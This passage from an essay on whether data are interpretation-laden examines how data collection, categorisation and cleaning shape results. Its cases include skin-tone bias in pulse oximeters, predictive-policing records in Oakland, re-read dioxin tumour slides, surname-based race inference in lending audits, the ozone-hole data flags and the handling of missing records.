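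Later studies mostly agree. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* found more occult hypoxaemia in Black than in White patients outside intensive care in American veterans' hospitals. *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children* found occult hypoxaemia rates of 9.6% for Black children and 5.8% for White children. But Barker and Wilson (2022), in *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry*, tested a device on 75 healthy volunteers while lowering their oxygen, and found average errors of only −0.20 percentage points for Black volunteers and −0.05 for White ones. Both are executives of Masimo, which makes the device, and healthy volunteers in a laboratory are easier to measure than patients in intensive care. However, Masimo had calibrated the device on nearly equal numbers of dark-skinned and light-skinned people,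 so the result may also mean that manufacturers can avoid much of the error.

Most of these studies used race as a stand-in for skin colour. Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, measured skin colour directly, with a spectrophotometer on the back of the hand. They tested five models of fingertip oximeter that the National Health Service in England had given to Covid patients at home, using 903 patients in 24 intensive care units. Readings averaged 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for patients with darker skin than for patients with lighter skin. This difference matters because the home scheme told people to seek help at 94% or below, and many patients were close to that threshold. When true saturation was 92% or lower, the share of readings above 94% ranged across the five models from 7.6% to 62.2% for darker skin, and from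 1.2% to 26.9% for lighter skin. False alarms were rarer for patients with darker skin.

It is less clear how much harm this has done. The review *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes* found that occult hypoxaemia is probably more common in Black patients, but that there were too few comparable studies to be sure whether its clinical effects differ by race. The error can also affect other diagnoses. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports that scoring sleep studies by oxygen level picked up about 20% fewer of the breathing events detected from airflow in Black participants than in white participants.

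American regulators have moved slowly. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned in 2021 that skin pigmentation can affect the accuracy of pulse oximeters, according to its *Pulse Oximeters* page. In January 2025 it published draft guidance on testing and labelling to replace a 2013 version. The 2013 guidance asked manufacturers to test each device on at least ten healthy people, including at least two with dark skin, or 15% of the group if that was more. An average over such a group could look good even if the device read too high for those two. The new draft, the FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*, would not be binding even in final form, and the FDA expects some existing devices to meet its criteria without major changes. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finishing it is only a second-tier priority for fiscal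 year 2027.

The oximeter is a better case for the argument from collection than the pendulum, because two instruments gave different readings of blood oxygen, and the difference depended on skin colour. The arterial test showed which reading was wrong, so nobody concluded that blood oxygen is a matter of interpretation. But a hospital that kept only the oximeter readings would have had nothing to check them against, and its records would have made Black patients look healthier than they were. An auditor who used those records as ground truth would have found that patients with equal readings got equal treatment.

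### Drug crime in Oakland

Crime has no equivalent of the arterial blood test. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) wanted to know how far police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, differed from actual drug crime, so they had to estimate the actual crime themselves. They created a synthetic population, a simulated set of residents matching the city's demographics, and used the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health to estimate how many drug users lived in each square of a grid of the city.

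The two maps looked very different. Police had recorded drug arrests mostly in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, two areas where most residents were poor and not white. These areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas. Estimated drug use was spread much more evenly and varied mainly with the population of each square.

Lum and Isaac then ran the police records through an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sells crime-prediction software to police forces. The algorithm, adapted from earthquake models, uses only the type, place and time of past recorded crimes to predict the next day's crime rate in each square. For every day of 2011, Lum and Isaac noted which squares it would have flagged for extra patrols. The algorithm would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate,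 although estimated drug use was about the same across these groups.

They also simulated what would happen if patrols affected the records. Each time the algorithm flagged a square, they added 20% to the crimes observed there and fed the result into later predictions. The gap in predicted crime between flagged squares and the rest grew wider than it did without the extra crimes. The 20% was an assumption, so the simulation shows how a feedback loop could work but not how large it would be in a real city. The Markup (2021) points out that the study didn't use any predictions PredPol had made for a police force.

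Lum answered several other objections from critics in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*. Some objected that PredPol uses crime reports rather than arrests. Lum replied that the Oakland data, despite the article's wording, also included reported drug crimes that led to no arrest. To the objection that people don't always take drugs where they live, she answered that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession, not dealing. This is reasonable, but a map of users' homes may not represent the other third or so of the incidents well. The estimates also came from a national survey, so they could have missed a concentration of drug use peculiar to one neighbourhood. A gap of 200 to 1 is hard to explain that way, but the true gap between records and crimes could be smaller than the maps suggest.

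PredPol gave a different answer, telling Mic in *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* that it doesn't predict drug crime, because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. This is a good defence of the product, but in making it PredPol conceded Lum and Isaac's point about the records. The defence also fits moderate empiricism, since PredPol was claiming that some crime records depend less than others on what the police decide. The company's founders later studied Los Angeles and, according to The Markup, found about the same overall arrest rate for people of colour whether software or human analysts chose the hot spots. This suggests that the software was no worse than the analysts, but the same records could have biased both.

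### Choosing a question without choosing its answer

The main objection to the argument from collection is the moderate empiricist's point that choosing a question is different from choosing its answer. Robert Millikan designed his oil-drop experiment on the assumption that electric charge comes in equal units, and he described his results in those terms. The assumption determined what he measured, but as Woodward points out in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Millikan could still have found that charge doesn't come in equal units.

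Some choices come close to guaranteeing an answer. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson describes researchers who assume that divorce is bad for families and so ask divorced people only about its bad effects. They may record every reply accurately, but they can't discover that divorce improved anyone's life. Anderson objects to research "rigged in advance" in this way, not to values in research as such. Research on home births in the United States is a subtler case. Kristen Intemann, another philosopher, notes that studies finding home births less safe than hospital births for low-risk parents usually count deaths, which are rare in both settings. They leave out caesareans and episiotomies (surgical cuts to widen the birth canal), which are relatively common in hospitals. Even if the death counts are right, the broader conclusion that home births are "less safe" depends on someone's decision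 about which harms to count.

Old records give the objection more support, because people can use them to answer questions their makers never asked. Babylonian astronomers timed eclipses for centuries. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they did it for astrology, while Stephenson, Morrison and Hohenkerk (2016), in *Measurement of the Earth's rotation*, mention a wish to predict eclipses better. Geophysicists now use the records for an unrelated purpose, to work out how fast the Earth's rotation is slowing.

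The tides act as a brake on the Earth, so days used to be slightly shorter. The difference is a matter of milliseconds, but it adds up over hundreds of thousands of days. Astronomers can calculate when an ancient eclipse happened on a perfectly steady clock, and compare this with the time of day at which people saw it. If tides were the only influence, the accumulated difference in seconds would be

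ΔT = 42 × (t − 18.2)²,

where t is the year in centuries. For 700 BC, t is about −7, which gives roughly 26,700 seconds, or 7.4 hours.

Stephenson and colleagues analysed more than 180 Babylonian timings, along with Chinese, Greek and Arab records and modern observations. They found that the day has lengthened by an average of 1.8 milliseconds per century, while tides alone would add 2.3. At the lower rate, the difference for 700 BC is about 5.8 hours instead of 7.4. The Babylonians at that time usually gave intervals only to the nearest 20 or 40 minutes, which was precise enough to tell the two figures apart. Using more eclipse reports, *Addendum 2020 to 'Measurement of the Earth's rotation'* (2021) puts the observed slowing at about 72% of what tides alone would cause.

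This reuse also required interpretation. Someone had to translate the tablets and convert times measured from sunrise or sunset into modern ones. When a tablet's date is lost, historians can sometimes restore it by calculating which eclipse fits the description. Stephenson and colleagues excluded isolated records dated this way, because the calculation already assumes a value for ΔT, the quantity they wanted to estimate.

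The argument from collection therefore shows that every dataset is selective, but not that the selection determined any particular answer. That depends on whether the missing records are related to what people want to know. Historians think that fewer than 10% of the Babylonian astronomical records survive. But a tablet's chance of surviving did not depend on how fast the Earth was turning, so the losses make the estimate of that speed less precise without biasing it. In Oakland, a drug crime's chance of entering the records depended on where the police were looking, and collecting more records in the same way would not have corrected that.

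## Deciding which cases count as the same

Any count of drug crimes in Oakland puts possession and dealing under one heading. Someone worried about addiction might count only possession, while someone worried about violence might count only dealing. Their maps of drug crime could differ even if the police had recorded every crime in the city.

The *argument from categorisation* starts from the premise that no two events are alike in every respect. Anyone who counts events therefore has to choose which similarities make them the same kind of event. People make that choice for a purpose, and a different purpose would have produced different groups and a different total. Defenders of the interpretation thesis conclude that every count contains an interpretation, even if nobody left anything out.

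Geoffrey Bowker, who coined the slogan about raw data, made this case with the sociologist Susan Leigh Star in *Sorting Things Out* (1999). Their examples include the international classification of diseases and the racial classification of people in apartheid South Africa. South African officials assigned each person to a racial group, which determined where the person could live and whom they could marry. They sometimes put members of one family in different groups. Bowker and Star argue that every classification favours some points of view over others, and that people stop noticing this once forms and routines depend on the classification.

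The philosopher Ian Hacking added that people, unlike stones or tumours, can react to how others classify them. He called this a *looping effect*. One of his examples is multiple personality, which doctors rarely diagnosed before the 1970s. As the diagnosis spread, some patients learned how others expected people with the condition to behave and began to behave that way. Their behaviour in turn changed how doctors understood the condition. Even an accurate count of such patients could therefore be partly a result of earlier counts.

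A category can be conventional and still be informative. Many doctors call a temperature of 38°C or more a fever. Nothing special happens in the body at 38°C, and doctors could have settled on 37.8°C instead. But a nurse who hears that a patient has a fever learns something about the chance of an infection, and would learn nearly the same thing with the other cut-off. The doctors' choice of cut-off doesn't determine whether the people above it are sicker than the people below it. So it matters how much a result changes when someone moves the cut-off to another reasonable value.

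### One set of slides, three tumour counts

In 1978 Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of TCDD, the most toxic dioxin. They had given it to rats for two years, close to a rat's natural lifespan, and then examined slides of tissue from their organs for tumours. Regulators relied heavily on the results when they set limits for dioxins in the environment. The pathologist Robert Squire re-examined the female rats' liver slides in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and a team of seven pathologists examined them again in 1990 at the request of the paper industry.

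The counts below are of female rats with any liver tumour, benign or malignant. They come from EPA's *Carcinogenicity of TCDD in Animals* (2003), a draft chapter of its review of dioxin. Doses are in nanograms (billionths of a gram) per kilogram of body weight per day.

| Dose | 1978 | 1980 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 of 86 | 16 of 86 | 2 of 86 |
| 1 | 3 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| 10 | 18 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
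| 100 | 34 of 48 | 33 of 47 | 18 of 45 |

The philosopher Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), uses these slides to argue that describing data can require value judgements. Nobody had repeated the experiment, so the counts changed only because people classified the same tissue differently. (Even the 1978 count is open to dispute. Douglas's table gives 20 rats rather than 18 at the 10-nanogram dose, apparently by adding 18 rats with benign growths to 2 with malignant ones. The lower figure would be right if those 2 rats had both.)

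Part of the change came from new definitions. In the mid-1980s, pathologists had adopted a revised system for classifying liver growths, and the 1990 team used it. But the team's seven members still disagreed about how to apply it, so they voted. In their published account, they reported consensus on a slide when at least four of the seven agreed.

Suppose 50 slides include 10 clear tumours and 10 borderline cases. A pathologist who counts none of the borderline cases reports a tumour rate of 20%, and one who counts them all reports 40%. If the first is wrong, dioxin will look safer than it is, and regulators may allow too much of it. If the second is wrong, companies may have to pay for controls that protect nobody. Because the cases are borderline, the tissue alone can't show which pathologist is right. Douglas concludes that the pathologist has to consider which mistake would be worse,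 and therefore how to weigh public health against the cost to industry. She extends the philosopher Carl Hempel's term *inductive risk*, the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, to the way scientists describe their data. The choice had practical stakes here, since the state of Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after the 1990 reading.

Douglas limits the role of values to helping decide how much evidence to demand. Wanting dioxin to be harmless is never a reason to call a growth benign, and values make no practical difference when a pathologist is almost certain what a slide shows.

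One objection is that the pathologists could have worked without knowing which rats had received dioxin. A cautious pathologist would then undercount tumours in every group, and the difference between the groups would stay roughly the same. Douglas agrees that this often helps, but it could not fully work here. At the two higher doses dioxin had visibly damaged the livers, so an experienced pathologist could recognise a high-dose rat from its slide. Most of the borderline cases were also in those groups, so calling them benign would have shrunk the difference the study was meant to measure.

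Another objection, which goes back to the philosophers Richard Jeffrey and Ernan McMullin, is that scientists should leave weighing the consequences to the people who use their results. Douglas answers that regulators can't weigh a risk they never hear about, and a regulator who reads "9 of 50" doesn't know how many of the other 41 were close calls. This seems right about the published counts, but it is also a reason to publish more detailed ones. The pathologists could have reported clear tumours, borderline cases and clearly healthy livers separately, or published the votes on each slide. Someone would still have to decide what counts as borderline, but much less would depend on that judgement.

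Douglas describes how pathologists ought to reason, but she doesn't show that anyone's values affected the counts. The tumour count at the 10-nanogram dose was highest in the reading for the regulator and lowest in the reading for the paper industry, which is suggestive. But the new definitions alone could account for much of the drop.

In all three readings, the tumour rate was no higher in rats on 1 nanogram than in untreated rats, but it was significantly higher in rats on 10 nanograms. EPA therefore took 10 nanograms as the lowest dose with a detectable effect on liver tumours under every reading. The size of the effect varied more. At that dose, the tumour rate exceeded the untreated rate by 26 percentage points in the first reading, 35 in the second and 16 in the third. The order reverses when the rates are divided instead of subtracted. The rate at 10 nanograms was nearly eight times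 the untreated rate in the 1990 reading, compared with about three times in the 1980 reading. The 1990 ratio is very imprecise because it depends on only two untreated rats with tumours, but it means that a stricter definition of a tumour doesn't make dioxin look safer on every measure.

### What agreement between raters shows

If the seven pathologists had agreed about every slide, another team using the same definitions would probably have reached similar counts. But people can agree often just by chance. Suppose two pathologists each call 10% of slides tumours. If they picked those slides at random, they would still agree on 82% of them, because both would say "healthy" 81% of the time and both would say "tumour" 1% of the time. *Cohen's kappa*, a common statistic, corrects for this:

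κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the two actually agree on 90% of slides, κ is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Even if the pathologists agreed perfectly (κ = 1), they could still be wrong, because people who trained with the same textbook can share its mistakes. They could also agree completely about which livers contained a certain kind of nodule without settling whether such nodules should count as tumours.

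Disagreement doesn't show that there is no right answer. Two doctors may disagree about whether a living patient's growth is dangerous, and what happens to the patient may show which was right. Nobody can find out what the rats' growths would have become, but that lack of evidence is no reason to think any answer would have been equally good.

### Self-reported, observed and inferred race

A fairness audit compares groups, so someone has to assign people to them first. *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (Andrus and Villeneuve, 2022) compares three ways of doing this. People can choose their own category, someone else can assign one by looking at them or at their records, or a statistical model can infer it. Andrus and Villeneuve think self-reports are probably the most accurate but often leave gaps, because many people decline to answer. Observers can fill in every entry, but less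 accurately. Inference is the cheapest method for large datasets, but Andrus and Villeneuve consider it the most likely to be wrong when used alone.

"Accurate" here mostly means matching what people would say about themselves, which isn't always what an auditor needs to know. A landlord who turns people away at the door acts on how they look to him. If he thinks a man who identifies as Native American is white, that perception is a better guide to how he will treat the man than the man's own answer. Andrus and Villeneuve accept this, and suggest using observers to build small, high-quality datasets for cases where discrimination probably depends on perceived race. Agreement between observers is useful evidence in such cases because the landlord will probably see what they see, even if they are all wrong about how the man identifies.

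More than appearance may also influence observers. *Still Searching for a True Race?* defends the finding that interviewers' racial classifications are related to the social status of the people they classify, against critics who had argued that measurement error could produce a pattern of the same size and direction. If the finding is right, it complicates an auditor's use of observed race to study income, because income may have affected the racial category as well as the other way round.

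Self-reports depend on the choices offered. In 2024 the US Office of Management and Budget revised the race and ethnicity categories that federal agencies use. Under the old standards, agencies asked about Hispanic ethnicity and race separately and counted people with origins in the Middle East or North Africa as white. The new standards combine the two questions into one, let people choose as many answers as apply, and add "Middle Eastern or North African" as a category. Agencies had until March 2029 to comply, but in 2025 the Office extended the deadline by six months while the Trump administration reviewed the change.

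Suppose a lender approves 70 of 100 applicants recorded as white under the old form. Ten of the 100 would choose only the new category on the new form, and 4 of those 10 were approved. Under the new form, the white approval rate becomes 66 of 90, or 73%. The lender hasn't changed any decision, but the gap between white applicants and every other group has moved by three points. An auditor who knows about the new form can allow for this by merging the categories again, but someone who has only the old records can't tell which applicants would have chosen the new category.

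Many companies have no records of race. *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 38 people from 26 organisations, nearly all for-profit technology companies, about how they check software for unfairness. Companies that collected their own data almost always had people's age and gender. Outside hiring, healthcare and some financial services, few interviewees had direct access to data on race, so most didn't test for racial bias. A product manager at a social media company said that at every assessment "people ask, 'Where's race?'" Some interviewees had tried inferring race, but their companies rarely used these methods. Andrus and Villeneuve call inference extremely common, so practice may differ between industries. Inference has certainly mattered in American lending.

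### Inferring race from a surname and an address

American companies that issue credit cards or car loans have to show that they don't discriminate by race, but generally may not require applicants to state their race. Regulators have therefore estimated it with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. It starts with census figures on the racial make-up of people with a given surname, and adjusts them for where the applicant lives:

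P(race | surname, place) = P(race | surname) × P(place | race) / S,

where S is the sum of the same product over all races, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

For example, suppose that 60% of people with the applicant's surname are Black and 40% are white. The applicant's neighbourhood is home to 1 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 3 in every 10,000 white Americans. Multiplying the surname and neighbourhood figures for each race gives a ratio of 0.6 × 1 to 0.4 × 3, or 1 to 2, so the applicant has a 33% chance of being Black and a 67% chance of being white. The multiplication assumes that surname and place of residence are unrelated among people of the same race. This would be false if, for instance, Black families with that surname mostly lived in a few towns.

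The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, used this method in a case that ended in a $98 million fine for a large car-loan company. Critics objected that the method exaggerates racial gaps. In *Fairness Under Unawareness*, Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) explained why it can exaggerate these gaps and why it can also understate them.

In one example, two neighbourhoods have 100 people each. The rich one has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and the poor one has 30 from A and 70 from B. An auditor knows where people live but not which group they belong to. The lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, so the true approval rates are 70% for A and 30% for B, a gap of 40 points. The usual approach is to assign a person to a group when the probability that they belong to it exceeds a threshold, such as 50%. Everyone in the rich neighbourhood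 then counts as A and everyone in the poor one as B. This moves 30 approved people out of group B and 30 rejected people out of group A, so the auditor estimates approval rates of 100% for A and 0% for B and reports a gap of 100 points.

Chen and colleagues propose a weighted estimate instead, which counts each person in the rich neighbourhood as 0.7 of a member of A and 0.3 of a member of B. Here it gives exactly the right answer, because the lender treats neighbours alike whatever their group. The next table adds two lenders. The second, also from Chen and colleagues, has an approval rate 10 percentage points higher for B than for A within each neighbourhood (80% against 70% in the rich one, 30% against 20% in the poor one). The third favours A over B by the same amounts.

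| Lender | True gap (points) | Threshold estimate | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats neighbours alike | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Favours B among neighbours | 10 | 46 | 18 |
| Favours A among neighbours | 30 | 54 | 22 |

In the third row, the lender treats people in the same street differently according to their group, which is the kind of discrimination an audit most needs to detect. The weighted estimate understates this discrimination by spreading each decision across both groups.

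Chen and colleagues then tested both methods on about 17 million American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, in which applicants had reported their own race. They inferred race from location alone, because the public records leave out surnames. The threshold method overstated the gaps in approval between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, and the weighted method understated them, because most people lived in areas where white applicants did better than their Black or Hispanic neighbours. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased the share of unclassified applicants from 6.5% to 63% and tended to make the overstatement worse.

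In that dataset the true gap lay between the two estimates. An auditor can't rely on this elsewhere, because both methods overstate the gap for the lender in the second row. Chen and colleagues could measure the errors only because they had self-reported race data, which credit card auditors usually lack. Knowing something about how a lender treats neighbours would at least show whether the weighted estimate is likely to be too high or too low.

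### Changing one attribute and nothing else

Even an auditor with perfect records of race and sex has to decide what comparison would reveal discrimination. A common approach is to ask whether the decision would have changed if the applicant's sex had been different and everything else the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that this question often makes no sense.

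They criticize the causal diagram, a set of variables joined by arrows from causes to effects, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl popularized. In one of Pearl's diagrams of university admissions, sex affects admission both directly and through choice of department. To isolate the direct effect, a researcher holds department fixed and varies sex. This requires *modularity*, the assumption that one can change one causal link without changing the others.

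Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that sex, as a social category, partly consists of the patterns that the diagram treats as its effects. They argue that being a woman in a society partly means being expected to choose some subjects and not others. They compare this to a diagram in which being Catholic causes people to attend Sunday Mass. If the link were modular, every Catholic could switch to Saturday services at a synagogue, and being Catholic would still mean what it means now and have all its other effects. They think this is plainly wrong, because Mass is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is.

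Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also ask why sex discrimination is a special kind of wrong. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them is irrational and unkind. But earlobes have no social meaning, so her decision doesn't add to a pattern that puts one group below another. If sex were only a bodily trait, like earlobes, rejecting women would be wrong in the same limited way. They infer that anyone who thinks sex discrimination is worse than that already accepts that sex is more than a bodily trait. Kohler-Hausmann's *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019) had made a similar case about race. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) extends the argument to software and warns that some fairness tests may depend on an incoherent theory of what race is.

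The earlobe example is persuasive about why discrimination matters, but it may not rule out the test. A smoke alarm can detect a fire without measuring what makes fires bad. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that one can vary a feature for one person, for example by telling an employer that a particular Catholic doesn't go to Mass. But they deny that this separates the effect of Mass from that of Catholicism in general. Someone who wants to know only how this employer treats two particular files may not need to separate those effects.

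*Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (Weinberger 2023) develops a reply of this kind. Many experiments on discrimination change a signal of race, such as the name on a job application, rather than race itself, and check whether employers respond differently. Weinberger holds that this causal test is compatible with the view that race is socially constructed. He concedes that causal facts alone can't settle whether something counts as a signal of race, because that also depends on sociological and moral questions. For instance, a name may suggest class as well as race, and researchers have to decide whether a response to class is part of the discrimination they are looking for.

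*What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) examines the related, now standard practice of defining the effect of race as the effect of perceived race. Perception is easier to vary than race, but researchers still have to say what an employer perceives. If "Black" brings to mind a neighbourhood, a school and an accent, holding those fixed while varying perceived race removes part of what the employer was reacting to.

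So the argument doesn't defeat a test that swaps names on otherwise identical applications, as long as researchers claim only that employers treated the names differently. It has more force when an analyst holds department or neighbourhood fixed, sees a gap disappear, and infers that the university or lender doesn't discriminate. The narrow test is very easy to run on software, since a programmer can change the race entry in an applicant's file and see whether the score changes. If it doesn't, the system may still be using the applicant's surname and address.

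## Deciding which records to correct or discard

A programmer who changes the race entry in an applicant's file usually starts with a file that someone has already *cleaned*. Cleaning means finding records that look wrong or incomplete and correcting, merging or removing them.

An employer's file of job applicants might contain *outliers*, values far from the rest, such as an age of 212. It might also have *missing values*, such as a blank where an applicant should have listed a qualification, and *duplicates* from people who applied twice. To find out how well its recruits did, the employer also has to match applications to later staff records, which is called *linkage*. If it matches only identical surnames, it will miss people who changed their names when they married, and in many countries most of those people are women.

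The *argument from cleaning* starts from the premise that mistaken records aren't labelled as mistakes. Someone has to decide that an age of 212 is a typing error, and then whether to change it to 21 or 22, leave it blank, or delete the applicant's record. Other people would decide differently and end up with a different dataset. Defenders of the interpretation thesis conclude that a dataset contains interpretation by the time anyone analyses it, even if everyone agreed about what to observe and how to classify it.

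The premise is true, but it doesn't show how much these decisions change the answer. The effect of cleaning is often easier to measure than the effect of collection, because anyone who has kept the original records can clean them another way and compare the results.

### Seven kinds of processing

In *Towards a Taxonomy of the Model-Ladenness of Data*, Bokulich argues that changing data does not necessarily make them less trustworthy. She supports this by describing seven ways scientists use models to produce or test data, with examples from the earth sciences.

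| Kind | What scientists do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion | Turn the quantity they measured into the one they want | Working out the depth of a rock layer from the time a sound takes to reach it and return |
| Correction | Remove the effects of unwanted causes | Subtracting the pull of nearby hills from a gravity reading |
| Interpolation | Estimate values that nobody measured | Filling gaps in a magnetic map of iron ore deposits |
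| Scaling | Move data from one scale to another | Using small cores of sediment to estimate how water flows through a whole aquifer |
| Fusion | Combine different types of data | Merging fossils, volcanic ash and magnetic reversals into one timeline |
| Assimilation | Combine measurements with a model's estimates, and keep updating the result | Forecasting volcanic eruptions |
| Synthetic data | Simulate data in order to test the other methods | Deleting parts of an invented fossil record to see whether a method can recover them |

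A correction can be much larger than the effect scientists are looking for. Geologists measure small differences in gravity to find earthquake faults. But gravity varies from about 9.78 m/s² at the equator to 9.83 m/s² at the poles, a difference of 0.05 m/s², or 5,000 milligals. The correction for nearby hills and valleys is at most some tens of milligals. Without correcting for latitude, geologists would mostly be measuring how far the instrument was from the equator.

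Assimilation goes further, because the model contributes to the recorded value. In the simplest version, scientists average the measurement and the model's estimate, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain. Suppose an instrument shows that the ground near a volcano has risen 10 mm, while a model predicts 16 mm. If the model's error variance is twice the instrument's, the measurement gets twice the weight, and the combined estimate is (2 × 10 + 16)/3, or 12 mm.

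Bokulich concludes that processed data are often more accurate than raw data, though bad processing can introduce features that aren't in the world. Synthetic data help catch these false features because their creator knows the right answer. A method that fails on synthetic data is unlikely to work on real data, although one that passes may still fail. So even if no dataset is free of human processing, that is no reason to prefer the uncleaned version.

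### Millikan's excluded oil drop

Discarding a reading is harder to defend than correcting it. On 16 April 1912, Robert Millikan recorded the second oil drop of the day, judged his apparatus to be working well, and wrote "Publish" beside the data. Later he calculated the electron's charge from this drop, found it didn't fit his other values, and wrote "Won't work". He published neither the result nor his reason for leaving it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which takes the story from Allan Franklin, comments that scientists need a better reason for excluding data than a conflict with their expectations.

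If a scientist drops readings because they disagree with the others, the remaining readings will agree more closely whether or not they are right. The five melting points of lead used earlier had a mean of 327.5°C and a standard error of 0.13°C. Dropping the lowest, 327.1°C, raises the mean to 327.6°C and reduces the standard error to 0.11°C, which makes the result look more precise even though the remaining measurements are the same as before.

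Bernard Katz, who recorded electrical activity in nerve fibres, had a better reason to ignore some of his readings. His teacher, A. V. Hill, walked heavily, and the equipment shook when Hill used the stairs outside the laboratory. Katz could easily tell when Hill's footsteps, rather than the nerve, had caused a reading. He would have had the same reason to discard such a reading even if it had matched his theory perfectly.

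### The ozone readings that NASA flagged

The best-known story about data cleaning is about the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In May 1985, Joseph Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone above their station had been falling sharply in September and October. NASA had been measuring ozone by satellite for years without reporting the decline. The Lawrence Hall of Science's *OZ6. The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85* gives the popular explanation that NASA scientists had instructed their computer to ignore readings outside the expected range, and found the low values only when they went back to their records after Farman's report.

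*The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018), by two of the NASA scientists involved, gives a different account. The satellite measured ultraviolet light, which software converted into an amount of ozone using 21 standard profiles of how ozone varies with height, with totals from 200 to 650 Dobson units. The software couldn't reliably convert readings far outside that range, so it flagged them. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2017), in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*, puts the lower cut-off at 180 units. On this account, the cut-off marked the limits of the calibration, and the flagged readings were kept.

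Processing was running about nine months late, so the team didn't see the data for October 1983 until June 1984. Bhartia and McPeters say the team found the problem within hours. They first suspected the satellite, which was well past its design life, but soon ruled that out. Then they compared its readings with those from a trusted ground station at the South Pole, which had recorded about twice as much ozone, a normal amount. The station's figures were wrong because, according to Schmidt, someone had read the wrong channels on the instrument, an error the station's scientists didn't report until 1986. Data from the following October did agree with the satellite. In December 1984 the team submitted a summary to a conference scheduled for the next August, but Farman's paper came out before the conference took place.

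Bhartia and McPeters have an obvious interest in this version, and the claim that the team noticed within hours rests on their own word. In an interview that a reader quotes below Schmidt's article, Farman recalled that NASA's system was flagging something like 70% of the October data and "no-one was looking at it". But Schmidt, who posted the conference abstract, accepts that the team had investigated the readings and believed them before Farman published.

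According to the NASA account, the cleaning rule delayed the discovery of the ozone hole much less than late processing and false readings from the South Pole did, although in the popular story expectations erased the discovery. Nobody flagged the South Pole readings because they looked normal, and a rule that flags only unusual values can't catch such errors. Because the flagged readings still existed, the team could process them again with extra profiles for low ozone. They extrapolated the first of these profiles from the old ones, but a later map based on better profiles shows much the same hole.

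### Forty incomplete applications

Missing records can matter as much as strange ones. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a job, and someone wants to compare the share of each group that is qualified. All of group A's records are complete, and 50 of those applicants are qualified. Group B has 60 complete records, 30 of them from qualified applicants, and 40 incomplete ones. Contacting the 40 applicants with incomplete records would show that 10 of them are qualified.

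| Treatment of the 40 incomplete records | Group A qualified | Group B qualified | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 50 of 100 (50%) | 30 of 60 (50%) | None |
| Follow them up | 50 of 100 (50%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 10 points |
| Count them as unqualified | 50 of 100 (50%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 20 points |

Dropping the incomplete records assumes that the people in them are qualified as often as the rest of their group. Here that is false, since 25% of them are qualified, compared with 50% of people with complete records. Filling each gap with the group's average makes the same assumption and gives the same wrong answer.

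Without follow-up, the complete records don't determine the gap between the groups. If x of the 40 people are qualified, group B's rate is (30 + x)/100, which could be anything from 30% to 70%. The gap could therefore be up to 20 points in either direction. A moderate empiricist would recommend contacting the 40 people to replace the assumption with an observation.

An employer might still have a good reason, such as a deadline, to count incomplete applications as unqualified. But the employer is then deciding who should bear the consequences of a missing document rather than estimating how many people are qualified.

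Sometimes nobody consciously decides which records to correct or discard. *Fairness and Missing Values* (2019) points out that many machine-learning libraries delete or replace missing values by default, and warns that this can bias the sample and affect fairness. A database search can also leave people out before cleaning starts. In *Transparency, Fairness, Data Protection, Neutrality*, Abiteboul and Stoyanovich (2018) imagine a search that returns 900 men and 100 women, when a slightly looser one would have returned 1,000 men and 500 women. They suggest that loosening the search may be a better remedy than adjusting the decisions afterwards.

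### The sampling error in ProPublica's data

ProPublica's file on COMPAS, the risk-scoring tool, shows how a reasonable-looking rule for dropping people can go wrong. ProPublica collected arrest records up to the end of March 2016 and wanted to know who had reoffended within two years of their assessment. It should therefore have left out everyone assessed after 1 April 2014, whom it had followed for less than two years. But as Matias Barenstein explains in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, it kept anyone it had followed for two years and anyone who had reoffended within two years, so people assessed after the cutoff stayed in the file only if they had reoffended.

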